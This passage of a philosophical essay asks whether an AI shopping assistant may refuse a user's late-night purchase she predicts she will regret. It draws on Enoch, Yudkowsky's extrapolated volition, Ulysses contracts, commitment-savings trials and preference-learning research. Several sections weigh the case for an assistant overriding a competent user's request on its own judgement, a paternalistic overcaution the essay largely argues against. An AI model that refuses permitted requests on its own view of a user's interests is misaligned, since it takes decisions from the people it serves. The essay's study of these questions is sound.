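Its implications for Maya are less clear because, as with Frankfurt's account, what is deepest in her may not be what she judges best. Depth favours the flat if her late-night shopping is a habit she would be glad to lose, like the fear of needles, but it may favour the coat if her love of clothes goes deeper than her plan to save.

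If the shopping is just a habit, Maya resembles the conscious man who fears needles, because both are awake and giving an instruction that comes from a desire they would rather not have. Enoch isn't sure that a doctor may override this man even to save his life, and getting Maya a flat slightly sooner is a far weaker reason to override her. The comparison isn't exact, because the doctor would have to hold the man down, while the assistant would only have to do nothing. But it should worry anyone who thinks we can simply ignore an alienated desire.

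### The believer who gives in

Enoch also discusses an akratic patient, an example that comes from the philosopher Alec Walen. The patient is as committed to Christian Science as anyone, but when he is likely to die, he gives in to the temptation to go on living and asks for the transfusion.

It seems clear to Enoch that the doctors should give it to him, but he warns that this may have little to do with hypothetical consent. We may think they should because Christian Science is wrong, or because the man has very good reasons to live. Readers who think the religion is mistaken will be pleased that he gave in, much as participants in the true-self experiments sided with whichever impulse they approved of. No similar belief supports granting Maya's request, since no one thinks she urgently needs the coat.

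Suppose the same man is unconscious, but would have given in and agreed to the transfusion if he had been awake. His deep commitments are a reason against the transfusion, and his hypothetical consent is a reason for it. Enoch admits he doesn't know what to say about this case. He suggests the man may fall between a steadfast believer, who would have refused, and a non-believer, who would have agreed without any conflict. If so, the doctor should give some weight to both what the man would have said and what he is committed to.

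Maya's version of this case is easier. Suppose she falls asleep at eleven on Wednesday, and the coat will sell out at midnight. The assistant predicts, correctly, that if she were awake she would order it and say she knew she would regret it. Surely the assistant shouldn't buy it for her. Part of the reason is that nobody should spend another person's money without permission. But if she had been hunting for that coat for a year and wanted it wholeheartedly, an assistant that bought it would at least have an excuse, and she might be grateful. The assistant has no such excuse when it knows only that she would have given in.

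So a lapse that the assistant only predicts gives it almost no reason to order the coat. If Maya's instruction to order it gives the assistant more reason, that must be because she actually gave the instruction.

### The salt

Enoch explains what the actual order adds with an example from his own dinner table. His daughter, who worries about his health, sometimes won't pass him the salt. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists that he understands the risks, that it is his body and his life, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even though eating bland food doesn't stop him from living by his deep commitments.

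He concludes that people care about autonomy for at least two reasons. One is sovereignty, the final say that his daughter denies him. The other is non-alienation, which means living in line with one's own deep commitments.

Enoch answers Ronald Dworkin with a general test for idealisation, the move from people's actual attitudes to those they would have under better conditions. The test asks why the actual thing matters and whether the hypothetical version serves the same purpose. Water matters to a thirsty person because it quenches thirst, and hypothetical water doesn't. Consent sometimes matters because it keeps a person's life in line with her commitments, and there hypothetical consent may do just as well. When consent matters because the decision belongs to her, hypothetical consent is useless. If Enoch has decided to have salt, it is irrelevant that he would have decided otherwise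 in some other frame of mind.

Consent to sex shows how strong sovereignty can be. When someone has said no, the fact that she would have agreed under other conditions never makes it permissible to go ahead, even if her refusal came from a desire she doesn't endorse. Enoch thinks political authority is similar. A ruler who governs in a way that fits all his subjects' deep commitments is still a dictator if they have no say.

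Sovereignty can allow a little idealisation. Enoch imagines a composer who seems to have written a wrong note in a score. A musician who corrects it may be doing what she decided. But if she insists that the note is right, he can't claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it. He might claim to serve her deeper musical commitments, but that is a different defence. Likewise, an assistant that notices Maya has typed size 40 instead of 14 can query the size on her authority, but it can't claim that authority to cancel the coat while she is telling it to go ahead.

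### Two values and one coat

If the assistant orders the coat, it respects Maya's sovereignty but helps her act against something she may be deeply committed to. If it refuses, it may protect that commitment but takes the decision away from her. A designer who says she would have agreed to the refusal answers only the worry about alienation.

"The last say" is hard to read as belonging to Maya's judgement rather than her choice, though a defender of refusal could return to the claim, raised by Cholbi's account, that her judgement is her real decision. Suppose Enoch had told his daughter, "I know I shouldn't, but pass it." If she refused, she could truthfully say they agreed he shouldn't have the salt, but he would still have asked for it and she would still be deciding what went on his dinner.

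A designer could make a stronger case by admitting that refusing overrides Maya's sovereignty and arguing that something else outweighs it. Enoch leaves room for this, since he thinks we may sometimes want to change the composer's score over her protests and doesn't rule out treating the conscious man who fears needles. But the designer has to say what refusing achieves. In the coat case, refusing gets Maya a flat slightly sooner and spares her one regret, which doesn't seem enough to justify taking a decision from an adult who understands it. Preventing the loss might be enough if she asked the assistant to bet her whole deposit on a horse.

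The designer could also question whether sovereignty has any weight of its own. Enoch leaves open the possibility that only non-alienation is valuable in itself, and that having the last say matters because people usually use it to follow their commitments. On that view, the akratic Maya's order would carry little weight, since it goes against her commitments. The salt example is a reason to doubt this view, because Enoch's daughter seems to do something wrong even though his commitments are safe. Someone could answer that we object out of habit, because people who lose the last say usually lose more than salt. Enoch doesn't claim to have refuted this answer.

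His later work doesn't resolve the conflict either. In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) starts by assuming that a life is better, other things being equal, if the person's own values and choices shape it, but Maya's values and her choice on Wednesday night would shape her life differently.

### Extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal for acting on hypothetical wishes is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which is about what a superintelligent machine should do if people could build one that reliably pursued the goal they gave it. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in box B but guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knew this and handed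 him box A without comment wouldn't be helping him.

Yudkowsky extends the idea from Fred to all of humanity. The machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, but only where those wishes largely agree. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defends the plan as an alternative to programming a machine with one particular moral theory, which would immediately raise philosophical and ethical difficulties. In his later account on Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky adds that nobody should attempt this with the first advanced AI they build.

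Anyone who refuses Maya because of what she would want under better conditions puts her volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, ahead of her decision, though his proposal was not meant for shopping assistants.

In the boxes example, Fred is like the mistaken Maya, who lacks one fact. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is closer to akrasia. Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to grow into someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. In this example, Yudkowsky removes a motive that Fred would like to be without, as well as adding information.

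Yudkowsky saw the danger of letting people override one another's choices in this way. He measures the distance between a person's decision and her volition by how hard the volition would be to explain to her. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she couldn't understand it at all. He says that in everyday life, a person helping a friend should never go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

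Yudkowsky has a different rule for genies, and by extension for superintelligent machines. Suppose a genie explains to Fred that his wish will kill him, Fred tells it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred.

Neither rule settles Maya's case. The rule for human helpers is to stop when the other person disagrees, but Maya has just said herself that she would be better off without the coat. She is already very close to the person who would have chosen differently, and she still wants the order placed. The rule for genies fits wishes that kill people, and the stakes here are much lower.

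Enoch's test applies to Yudkowsky's proposal, though Enoch doesn't discuss it. Fred asked for box A only to get the diamond, so if we care about his request because we want to help him get what he wants, we can legitimately replace it with the request he would have made. But Yudkowsky also wants to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny, which sounds like sovereignty. If so, Enoch's remark about the dictator is a problem for the proposal, because a machine that does what improved versions of people would want hasn't thereby given the actual people a say.

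Yudkowsky answers that if people's extrapolated volitions turned out to oppose the arrangement, the machine would replace itself with something else or shut down. He also expects people to vote directly once they are wise enough, which would give them a real say. Until then, only their extrapolated volitions can end the arrangement, and living people have to hope that the machine has predicted those volitions correctly.

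### Which improved Maya?

There is more than one way to improve a person, and different improvements can point to different choices. The Arbital account includes better self-control among the conditions. A Maya with perfect self-control would leave the coat, but only because self-control means acting on her judgement. Whoever picks that condition has already picked the answer. Arbital concedes that this raises the question of which parts of the self ought to control which others. Other conditions are less predictable:

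| If Maya... | She might want to... |
|---|---|
| had better self-control | leave the coat |
| knew how she would look back on her twenties at seventy | order it, if by then she regrets her thrift more than her spending |
| were more the person she wishes she were | leave it if she wishes she were careful, or order it if she wishes she were splendid |
| thought about it for another week | do either |

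Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, had long leaned towards the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he came to doubt that such a version can serve as a privileged authority, at least without some strong empirical assumptions. He names three problems: circularity, indeterminacy and "passivity". The table illustrates indeterminacy. If we try to remove the indeterminacy by asking which improvements Maya herself would choose, we risk circularity, because we then have to say which Maya we are asking.

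Yudkowsky avoids the circularity by starting with Maya as she is. You ask what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then ask what that wiser Maya would count as wisdom, and repeat until the answers stop changing. Starting with the wiser Maya would be circular, because you would need to know what wisdom was to find her. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might still settle on different results, and he is fairly relaxed about this as long as people could live well under any of them.

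He responds to indeterminacy by saying that where the extrapolation is unpredictable, a machine should leave people's options open rather than guess. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but you can still help him. You could offer all three and see which he takes, or work out what he would ask for if he understood that his preferences were circular. You could also let him choose his own toppings and just make sure nobody has poisoned the pizza.

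This is a sensible reply, but accepting it means giving up the case for refusing Maya. If her improved selves disagree about the coat, the assistant should make sure she knows about the returns policy, the equivalent of checking for poison, and then let her choose. To justify refusing, the designer would need to show that nearly all of those selves would want the assistant to refuse.

Yudkowsky suggests that a person's improved selves should find it easier to veto an action than to demand one, which might help the designer. "You're going to predictably regret that!" would then count for more than "Do this". Later in the same paper he reduces this to an optional extra. In any case, it favours refusal only if refusing is the safe option, and people can regret self-denial too.

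Carlsmith uses "passivity" for the mistake of treating your idealised self as someone who already has the answers, so that you only need to work out what she would say. In his summary of the essay, he says that you can't do this forever and have to "actively create yourself", often in the here and now. If he is right, nobody can discover whether Maya is really a saver or a lover of clothes by predicting her more accurately, because the answer depends partly on what she makes of herself. That is a reason to let her choose. But her akratic order is an odd example of self-creation, since she disowns it as she gives it. She came closer to creating herself on Sunday, when she told the assistant what she was saving for and what she didn't want to buy.

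## Does earlier consent allow an assistant to refuse later?

So far Maya has told her assistant only what she is saving for and what she wants to avoid. Suppose that on Sunday she also says, "If I ask you for clothes late at night, refuse, even if I insist." On Wednesday the designer no longer has to guess whether she would have agreed to a refusal. But she agreed three days ago, and now she is telling the assistant to order the coat.

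### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them not to free him even if he begs. When he begs, they keep rowing.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). For Elster, a person binds himself when he sets something up in the outside world now to make it more likely that he will do a certain thing later. A decision alone doesn't count. Maya's original statement was only a resolution, but an instruction that the assistant will follow is more like Ulysses's ropes.

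The American economist Thomas Schelling collected modern cases of people who ask others to refuse their later requests, and asked what those others should do. In one, a pregnant woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during the birth even if she asks for it. Schelling noticed that the law gives such people little help. A person can't make a binding contract with herself, because whoever receives a promise can cancel it, and she would be the one receiving it.

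Ulysses's crew have an easy decision because he will die if they untie him, and the song seems to take away his self-control. If the assistant does what Maya asks, she will only end up with a coat, and she could still choose to go to bed instead. But like Ulysses, she foresaw that she would ask and gave her instruction for that reason. When she asks for the coat, she tells the assistant nothing that she hadn't allowed for on Sunday. If one request were enough to cancel the instruction, giving it would have been pointless.

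### The Russian nobleman

Why should Maya's wishes on Sunday count for more than her wishes now? Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist who means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who remains as someone else. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

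The wife may feel that only the young man could release her from her promise, and that he is gone. That would explain why the older man can't release her, even though people can normally cancel promises made to them. But if the older man really is someone else, it is hard to see what right the young man had to give away the older man's land.

Maya's case doesn't need this theory, because she is plainly the same person three days later. The case for refusing is also stronger in one way than it was with the nobleman, because the akratic Maya still thinks, as she types, that she should leave the coat. The assistant would be enforcing her current judgement, whereas the nobleman's wife would be enforcing one he no longer holds.

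Readers who want the wife to keep her promise may also be thinking of the peasants. Suppose a young miser fears that he will grow generous, and makes his wife promise never to let him give anything away. Few people would want her to keep that promise when he is fifty. If earlier selves had authority just because they came earlier, the young miser would have as much authority as the young socialist.

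### Can she take it back?

The case of Enoch's daughter, who wouldn't pass him the salt, can help show what Maya's instruction changes. Suppose he had asked her at breakfast to keep the salt from him at dinner, whatever he said. He couldn't object that she was interfering uninvited, and if he only grumbled, she could reasonably keep refusing. But if he told her seriously that he was taking back the request, most of us would expect her to pass the salt.

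So earlier consent can permit a refusal without permitting it for ever. There are several reasons to let Maya withdraw her consent whenever she likes. Consent to an operation normally lasts only as long as the patient goes on giving it. Maya also knew less about Wednesday on Sunday than she does now. Her old coat may have fallen apart on Tuesday, or her father may have died. And a rule she couldn't cancel would still bind her if she stopped wanting the flat.

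But a rule that Maya can cancel in the same message as her order hardly protects her. An assistant that never let her bind herself would also disregard a decision she made as an adult managing her own affairs. People give up some freedom to change their minds when they sign a lease, but a landlord relies on the lease, while only Maya relies on her rule. Mill thought there was an outer limit to such commitments, and that a person couldn't use his freedom to sell himself into slavery because he would be giving up all later use of it.

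Maya can also withdraw her consent to the refusal while still thinking the coat is a bad idea. If she writes only that she will regret the purchase, she has repeated her judgement but has not withdrawn her instruction, so the assistant may treat the order as the one she warned it about. If she writes, "I still think it's a bad idea, but I no longer want you to stop me," she has withdrawn her consent, and an assistant that still refuses needs some reason to give Sunday's decision priority over tonight's.

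Maya could be allowed to cancel the rule at any time, with the cancellation taking effect the next morning. She would still have the final say over the coat, but couldn't exercise it at 11.40 pm. Whether people want even this limited restriction, and whether it benefits them, are partly empirical questions.

### Savers and smokers

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a savings account with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients, and the bank offered the account to 710 of them, picked at random. Each client who opened one chose a date or an amount and couldn't withdraw any money until reaching it. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one. The contract allowed earlier withdrawals for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area. Nobody used these exceptions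 in the first six months.

After a year, clients assigned to the offer group had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos, about 8 dollars, more than a control group. That is about four-fifths of their starting savings, but the estimate is imprecise. A third group was visited and encouraged to save, but was not offered the new account. The average difference between this group and the offer group could be due to chance, though the offer made people more likely than the visit did to increase their savings at all.

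In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tried a harsher contract at the same bank. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed; otherwise the bank gave it to charity. The average client put in 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. Six months after the contracts ended, when no money was at stake, the researchers gave surprise tests. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which about 9 to 15 per cent had quit. Karlan and Zinman disclosed ties to stickK.com, a company that offers such contracts online.

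In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied 913 people in low-income areas of Mindanao. She offered half of them an account that required regular deposits, with a penalty for missed deposits that each client chose in advance. She offered another quarter the account that Ashraf and colleagues had tested. By the dates people had set for their goals, the offer of the regular-deposit account had raised average savings by 429 pesos, about three times as much as the other offer.

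Most clients with the regular-deposit account either finished their plan or stopped right after opening it. John takes this as evidence that bad luck, such as a sudden loss of income, was not the main cause of default. She thinks many clients had chosen penalties too small to overcome their problems with self-control.

*Appointments* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Malawi with 1,232 men at high risk of HIV. Some could stake about 80 per cent of an average day's income, which they would lose if they didn't go for a test.

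| Trial | What people agreed to | Share who accepted | What happened to those who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | No withdrawals before a goal | 28% | About half made no deposit after the first |
| Giné and colleagues | Pass a nicotine test or lose the savings | 11% | 66% failed |
| John, regular deposits | Keep depositing or pay a penalty | 27% | 55% defaulted |
| John, locked account | No withdrawals before a goal | 42% | 79% made no deposit after the first |
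| Derksen and colleagues | Take an HIV test or lose the stake | About 50% | 59% lost the stake |

### What the signers had agreed to

Gerald Dworkin thought that rational people would insure themselves against their own weakness. When the banks in these trials offered something similar, most people declined. Some may have had no trouble saving or quitting, some may have distrusted the bank, and others may have overrated their self-control. We can't tell from the take-up figures how many belonged to each group. But a designer who makes late-night refusals the default can't defend them by saying that nearly everyone would sign up.

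People who overrate their self-control are a particular difficulty because they need a commitment but see no reason to make one. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) uses an example that we can put into numbers. Writing a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday, and any effort the writer has to make today feels twice as great to her.

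- A naive writer doesn't expect to feel this way tomorrow. On Thursday she compares 2 today with 1.5 on Friday, so she waits. On Friday she compares 3 today with 2.25 on Saturday, and waits again.
- A sophisticated writer knows that she would put it off on Friday too. She compares 2 today with 2.25 on Saturday, and writes the report on Thursday.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, someone who knows about her bias but underestimates it can do as badly as someone unaware of it. John found something similar among her savers. At a given level of bias, the clients who seemed most aware of it were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. The clients who defaulted apparently understood the contract but misjudged themselves.

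Such a misjudgement probably doesn't invalidate consent when people stand to lose about a day's wage, as John's clients did. On Feinberg's sliding scale, consent to a small loss only has to be modestly voluntary. Some people who failed may also not have regretted signing. Giné and colleagues mention clients who said they had spent less on cigarettes, although they hadn't quit. But the defaults show that someone can sincerely ask to be bound and still choose terms that leave her worse off.

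Maya's instruction wouldn't fine her for giving in, so it is closer to the locked account, which has a different drawback. Some of John's clients set a target amount, stopped saving, and then couldn't withdraw what they had already put in. A badly drafted rule could similarly keep Maya from getting a coat she needs.

Derksen and colleagues also tested a gentler method. They let some men book an appointment for the HIV test, with a reminder call two days before. In the control group, 11 per cent of men got tested. Offering an appointment raised that rate by 16 percentage points, while offering a stake raised it by 8. An assistant could try something similar with Maya by offering to look at the coat with her at nine the next morning.

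### Binding directives in psychiatry

Some psychiatric patients can agree in advance to much more than a locked account. People with bipolar disorder may spend large sums during a manic episode. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) explains that such damage often happens before the risk is serious enough for doctors to admit them against their will. A patient can write a self-binding directive while she is well, asking doctors to step in earlier. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study carried out in Germany, a member of the treatment team also signs the directive, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

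The Netherlands is one of the few countries whose law provides for these directives. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) explains that a Dutch patient can consent in advance to specific forms of compulsory care. Doctors still need legal authorisation to act on the directive. In the regular procedure for compulsory care, a judge must find that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that the care is proportionate and a last resort. The law requires doctors to respect a competent patient's objection unless her life is in danger or she is a serious risk to others.

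The law has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle and colleagues, 2023) reports that few patients complete one and that doctors rarely use one to provide compulsory care. The risks it lists include difficulty deciding when a directive should take effect and failure to keep directives up to date.

Patients seem to like the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey, sent to a British charity's mailing list, of 932 people who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 77 per cent thought it a good idea to have a statement that would hold even if they disagreed with it during an episode, 13 per cent were undecided, and 10 per cent were against.

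Gergel and colleagues then studied the reasons 565 of them gave. Of the 463 supporters, 89 per cent said illness distorts their thinking. One supporter, who had already given staff permission to detain her if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Among the 65 opponents, about half had practical worries, such as the directive being out of date. Four in ten said their thinking when unwell is still valid, and as many objected that directives would violate their rights or disrespect them. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another said mania made them happy and productive, and that psychiatrists wouldn't believe it.

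Support among patients in general may be lower. Only 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed the questionnaire, and the question began with the claim that some people thought such a statement was a good idea.

These answers also don't support binding akratic people to their earlier instructions. Most respondents assumed that a directive would apply when they had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. A patient who can't weigh up her options has no competent decision for the directive to override, so her earlier consent is used instead. The akratic Maya has weighed up her options, and her earlier instruction conflicts with a decision she is competent to make. If the Dutch rule about competent objections applied to ordering a coat, her order would override that instruction.

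Some proposed contracts come closer to Maya's situation. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes agreements that doctors would enforce on patients who were probably still legally competent, such as a drug user who wants to give in to a craving. Doctors would have to detain these patients, though, while Maya's assistant would only have to leave an order unplaced, so a weaker form of consent might be enough.

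### Software that users can switch off

People already use software to hold themselves to plans, though they can usually override it easily. In *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021), Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein studied more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on websites they choose. Its milder measures include a timer on the page, and one of the harshest closes the page when time runs out. The harsher measures worked better. A typical visit to Facebook lasted 199 seconds with no measure and 135 seconds with a harsh one.

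Users tended to start with hard measures and move to easier ones. More than half ended up keeping the extension installed with every measure turned off. In one study, people could save their choice for an hour, a day or a week. They most often chose to have no measure for now, and most often asked HabitLab to ask again on the next visit. Kovacs and colleagues compare this to pressing a snooze button.

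These users seem to have kept their plan while repeatedly declining to act on it, as the akratic Maya does. A stricter tool might have helped them. But after months of snoozing, it becomes unclear whether a user still has a plan or only likes being asked.

*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, the Intent Assistant, which is built around a language model. It asks the user what she means to do, monitors her screen, and shows a reminder when she drifts off task. She can dismiss the reminder, and the system doesn't block anything. In a three-week trial with 22 people, participants were off task about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when a simpler program reminded them of their intention. Another language model measured the time off task, but participants' own ratings of how well they kept to their intentions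 also improved slightly, from 4.23 to 4.44.

In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) tested whether people need to be held to a choice. They built a video app with a Focus mode, which opens on a search box, and an Explore mode, which opens on recommendations. 46 Americans spent a week with each mode and a week with a version that let them switch freely. The switchable version generally gave users a greater sense of control and satisfaction and helped them keep to their goals, although the researchers had worried that easy switching would undermine people's intentions.

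The last two trials were short and small, and less is at stake in watching a distracting video than in buying a coat. Still, they suggest that an assistant should try a reminder before refusing, at least for users who haven't asked for anything stricter.

### "You will thank me"

Someone who interferes with a choice may rely on the person's expected approval later instead of their prior consent. Gerald Dworkin described parents' paternalism as a wager that the child will come to see its wisdom. A designer could make the same bet on Maya, expecting her to be glad by spring that she doesn't own the coat. That expectation would justify a refusal even if she had never given an instruction.

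On Wednesday night, however, the assistant can only predict that Maya will thank it. The prediction may also come true for the wrong reason. If an assistant refuses Maya clothes for two years, she may lose interest in them and then approve of the refusals by standards that the refusals helped to give her. She might thank another assistant just as warmly for spending two years encouraging her to dress splendidly. People also tend to accept how things turned out. Maya might be pleased with her savings if the assistant refuses and with her coat if it doesn't, in which case her gratitude is no evidence of which was better.

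A company that surveys its users has a further problem, because those who hated being refused may have stopped using the product.

Whether people bind themselves again once they are free is more informative than whether they say thank you. In the study by Ashraf and colleagues, 110 accounts with a goal date had matured within the year, and clients left their savings in 109 of them when they could have withdrawn the money. Inertia may explain part of this, and people may have learned to save by using the account. But leaving money locked up is a greater sacrifice than saying thank you. John also offered her clients a second round, and she thinks the results support the view that a significant share of them had signed up the first time by mistake.

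In the survey of people with bipolar disorder, 36 per cent of the supporters who gave reasons had been detained for treatment at least once, compared with 25 per cent of the opponents. Treatment may have helped to produce the supporters' approval, but it may have done so by restoring their ability to judge rather than giving them new standards. If a patient wanted the intervention before she fell ill and approves of it after she recovers, her approval doesn't depend on the treatment having changed her values.

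### What Maya's instruction should say

"Refuse, even if I insist" leaves too much open. Maya could say this on Sunday instead:

*Until the end of March, if I ask for clothes costing more than 50 dollars between ten at night and seven in the morning, don't order them that night. Tell me that you're waiting because I asked you to, and ask me again after nine. If I need them within two days, go ahead. I can cancel this rule whenever I like, but the cancellation starts the next morning.*

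Because the rule specifies the time, price and type of purchase, the assistant doesn't have to decide which purchases are foolish. Broad rules also tend to backfire. One person whom Choi and colleagues interviewed had to turn off a blocking program to study with online videos, then got distracted and wasted more time.

The end date matters because people forget to update their plans, as the bipolar patients feared. In March the assistant can ask whether Maya wants to renew the rule. It should ask when she isn't shopping and show her what it held back, so that she remembers what she went without as well as what she saved.

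The exception for urgent needs works like the exits in the Philippine savings contract. That bank asked for a hospital bill or a death certificate, but requiring such proof for a coat would be unreasonable. If Maya says there is a funeral on Friday, the assistant should take her word for it. She could lie, but she could also buy the coat on the shop's website, and a rule about clothes doesn't justify questioning her.

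Without the waiting period, the rule would not bind. A blog post, *Voluntary Paternalism* (2026), proposes a similar legal arrangement in which citizens choose which dangerous activities should be illegal for them, and can lift a ban only after a long delay. According to the post, some American states already let people add themselves to a list of people who may not be sold guns. The delay should be long enough for the temptation to pass, but no longer than the stakes justify. One night seems about right for a coat, while Maya might want a month before she could bet her deposit on a horse.

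If the coat sells out at midnight, holding the order until morning amounts to refusing it, and Maya loses something she wanted. The assistant should point out this risk on Sunday, before she agrees to the rule. If she accepts the risk then, the assistant may let the coat sell out on Wednesday, even while she is telling it to hurry.

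## Can a machine tell a lapse from a change of mind?

Maya has made no rule about most of what she buys, so on most nights her assistant would have to work out for itself whether she is lapsing or has changed her mind. Suppose its records show that she bought clothes after eleven on nine nights in the past year, but kept telling it that she was saving for a flat.

Maya's record could come from a woman who wants the flat but gives in every few weeks, or from one who loves clothes, doesn't much care about the flat, and talks about saving because all her friends do. Economists traditionally choose between these explanations by revealed preference, which assumes that people prefer whatever they pick. On that assumption, Maya prefers coats. But the assumption also rules out akrasia by definition, because anything she did would count as what she preferred.

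### Allowing for mistakes

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman gave a program the routes that simulated people took through a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. One person heads for the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If he had wanted doughnuts from the start, he would have gone to the other branch, which was closer. Another person takes a longer route to the café that doesn't pass a doughnut shop, as someone might if they expected to be tempted.

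The program considers many combinations of tastes, $U$, and biases, $b$, such as present bias or a false belief about which places are open. It scores each one by Bayes' rule:

$$P(U, b \mid \text{route}) \propto P(\text{route} \mid U, b)\, P(U, b)$$

A combination scores well if it makes the route likely and was plausible to begin with. For the man who went in, "prefers the café but gives in to nearby doughnuts" scores higher than "prefers doughnuts". Evans and his colleagues showed the same kinds of choices to people, who also explained some of them as lapses or mistakes.

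The same reasoning could help with Maya. If she buys clothes only after eleven, and has twice deleted her card from the shop's website, she looks more like someone who gives in to temptation than someone who loves clothes. But the program can only find the biases its designers included, and they have already decided that giving extra weight to the nearby doughnut is a bias rather than a taste.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that some decision of this kind is unavoidable. They split a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and very different pairs can produce it:

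| What Maya wants | How she turns it into action | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Coats | Perfectly | Orders the coat |
| Anything but coats | Perfectly backwards, so that she always does what she wants least | Orders the coat |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed habit of ordering coats | Orders the coat |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because each pair can be made to fit whatever she does in any situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the silly ones either, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that these are about as simple as any. The true account of her would probably be more complicated, because it would have to list all her particular biases. They concluded that an observer needs "normative" assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation cannot supply.

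Even if the assistant counts Maya's words as further behaviour, its designer still has to assume that people usually mean what they say about themselves. That assumption is reasonable, but without it "I know I will regret it" would not be evidence about her judgement.

Later work has mostly asked which assumptions are enough. In 2019 Rohin Shah and his colleagues tried to have a program learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. The program still needed help, such as some tasks where the person's goal was already known, or the assumption that people are close to rational. Language models have since made the problem less severe in practice. They learn from a large amount of human writing about temptation and regret, so they can readily suggest that Maya gave in, and they can ask her what she thinks.

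### The potato chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan state their normative assumption openly in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will move it, even while she reaches for another chip.

They think online platforms often make the host's mistake, even when trying to make their users happy. In their model, a user scrolls through a feed of posts or videos. Her reflective self gets an average value of $\bar{v}$ from each item while it is still interested, and gives up $W$, the value of whatever she could be doing instead. After each item, her reflective self stays interested with probability $q$. Each item grips her impulsive self with probability $p$, and she then moves on to the next item without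 considering whether to leave.

On average she sees $1/(1-q)$ items that her reflective self wants, followed by $p/(1-p)$ that it doesn't. The average length of a session, $T$, and its value to her reflective self, $S$, are therefore:

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression is negative, she doesn't open the app at all. Here are two invented feeds, with $\bar{v}$ at 3 and $W$ at 1 in both:

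| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Value to her reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science videos | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Celebrity gossip | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish these feeds. Suppose it makes the gossip more gripping and raises $p$ to 0.8. Sessions now last six items, which the platform counts as an improvement, but their value to her has fallen to zero. If $p$ goes any higher, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce they are deleting an account are often the ones who used it most.

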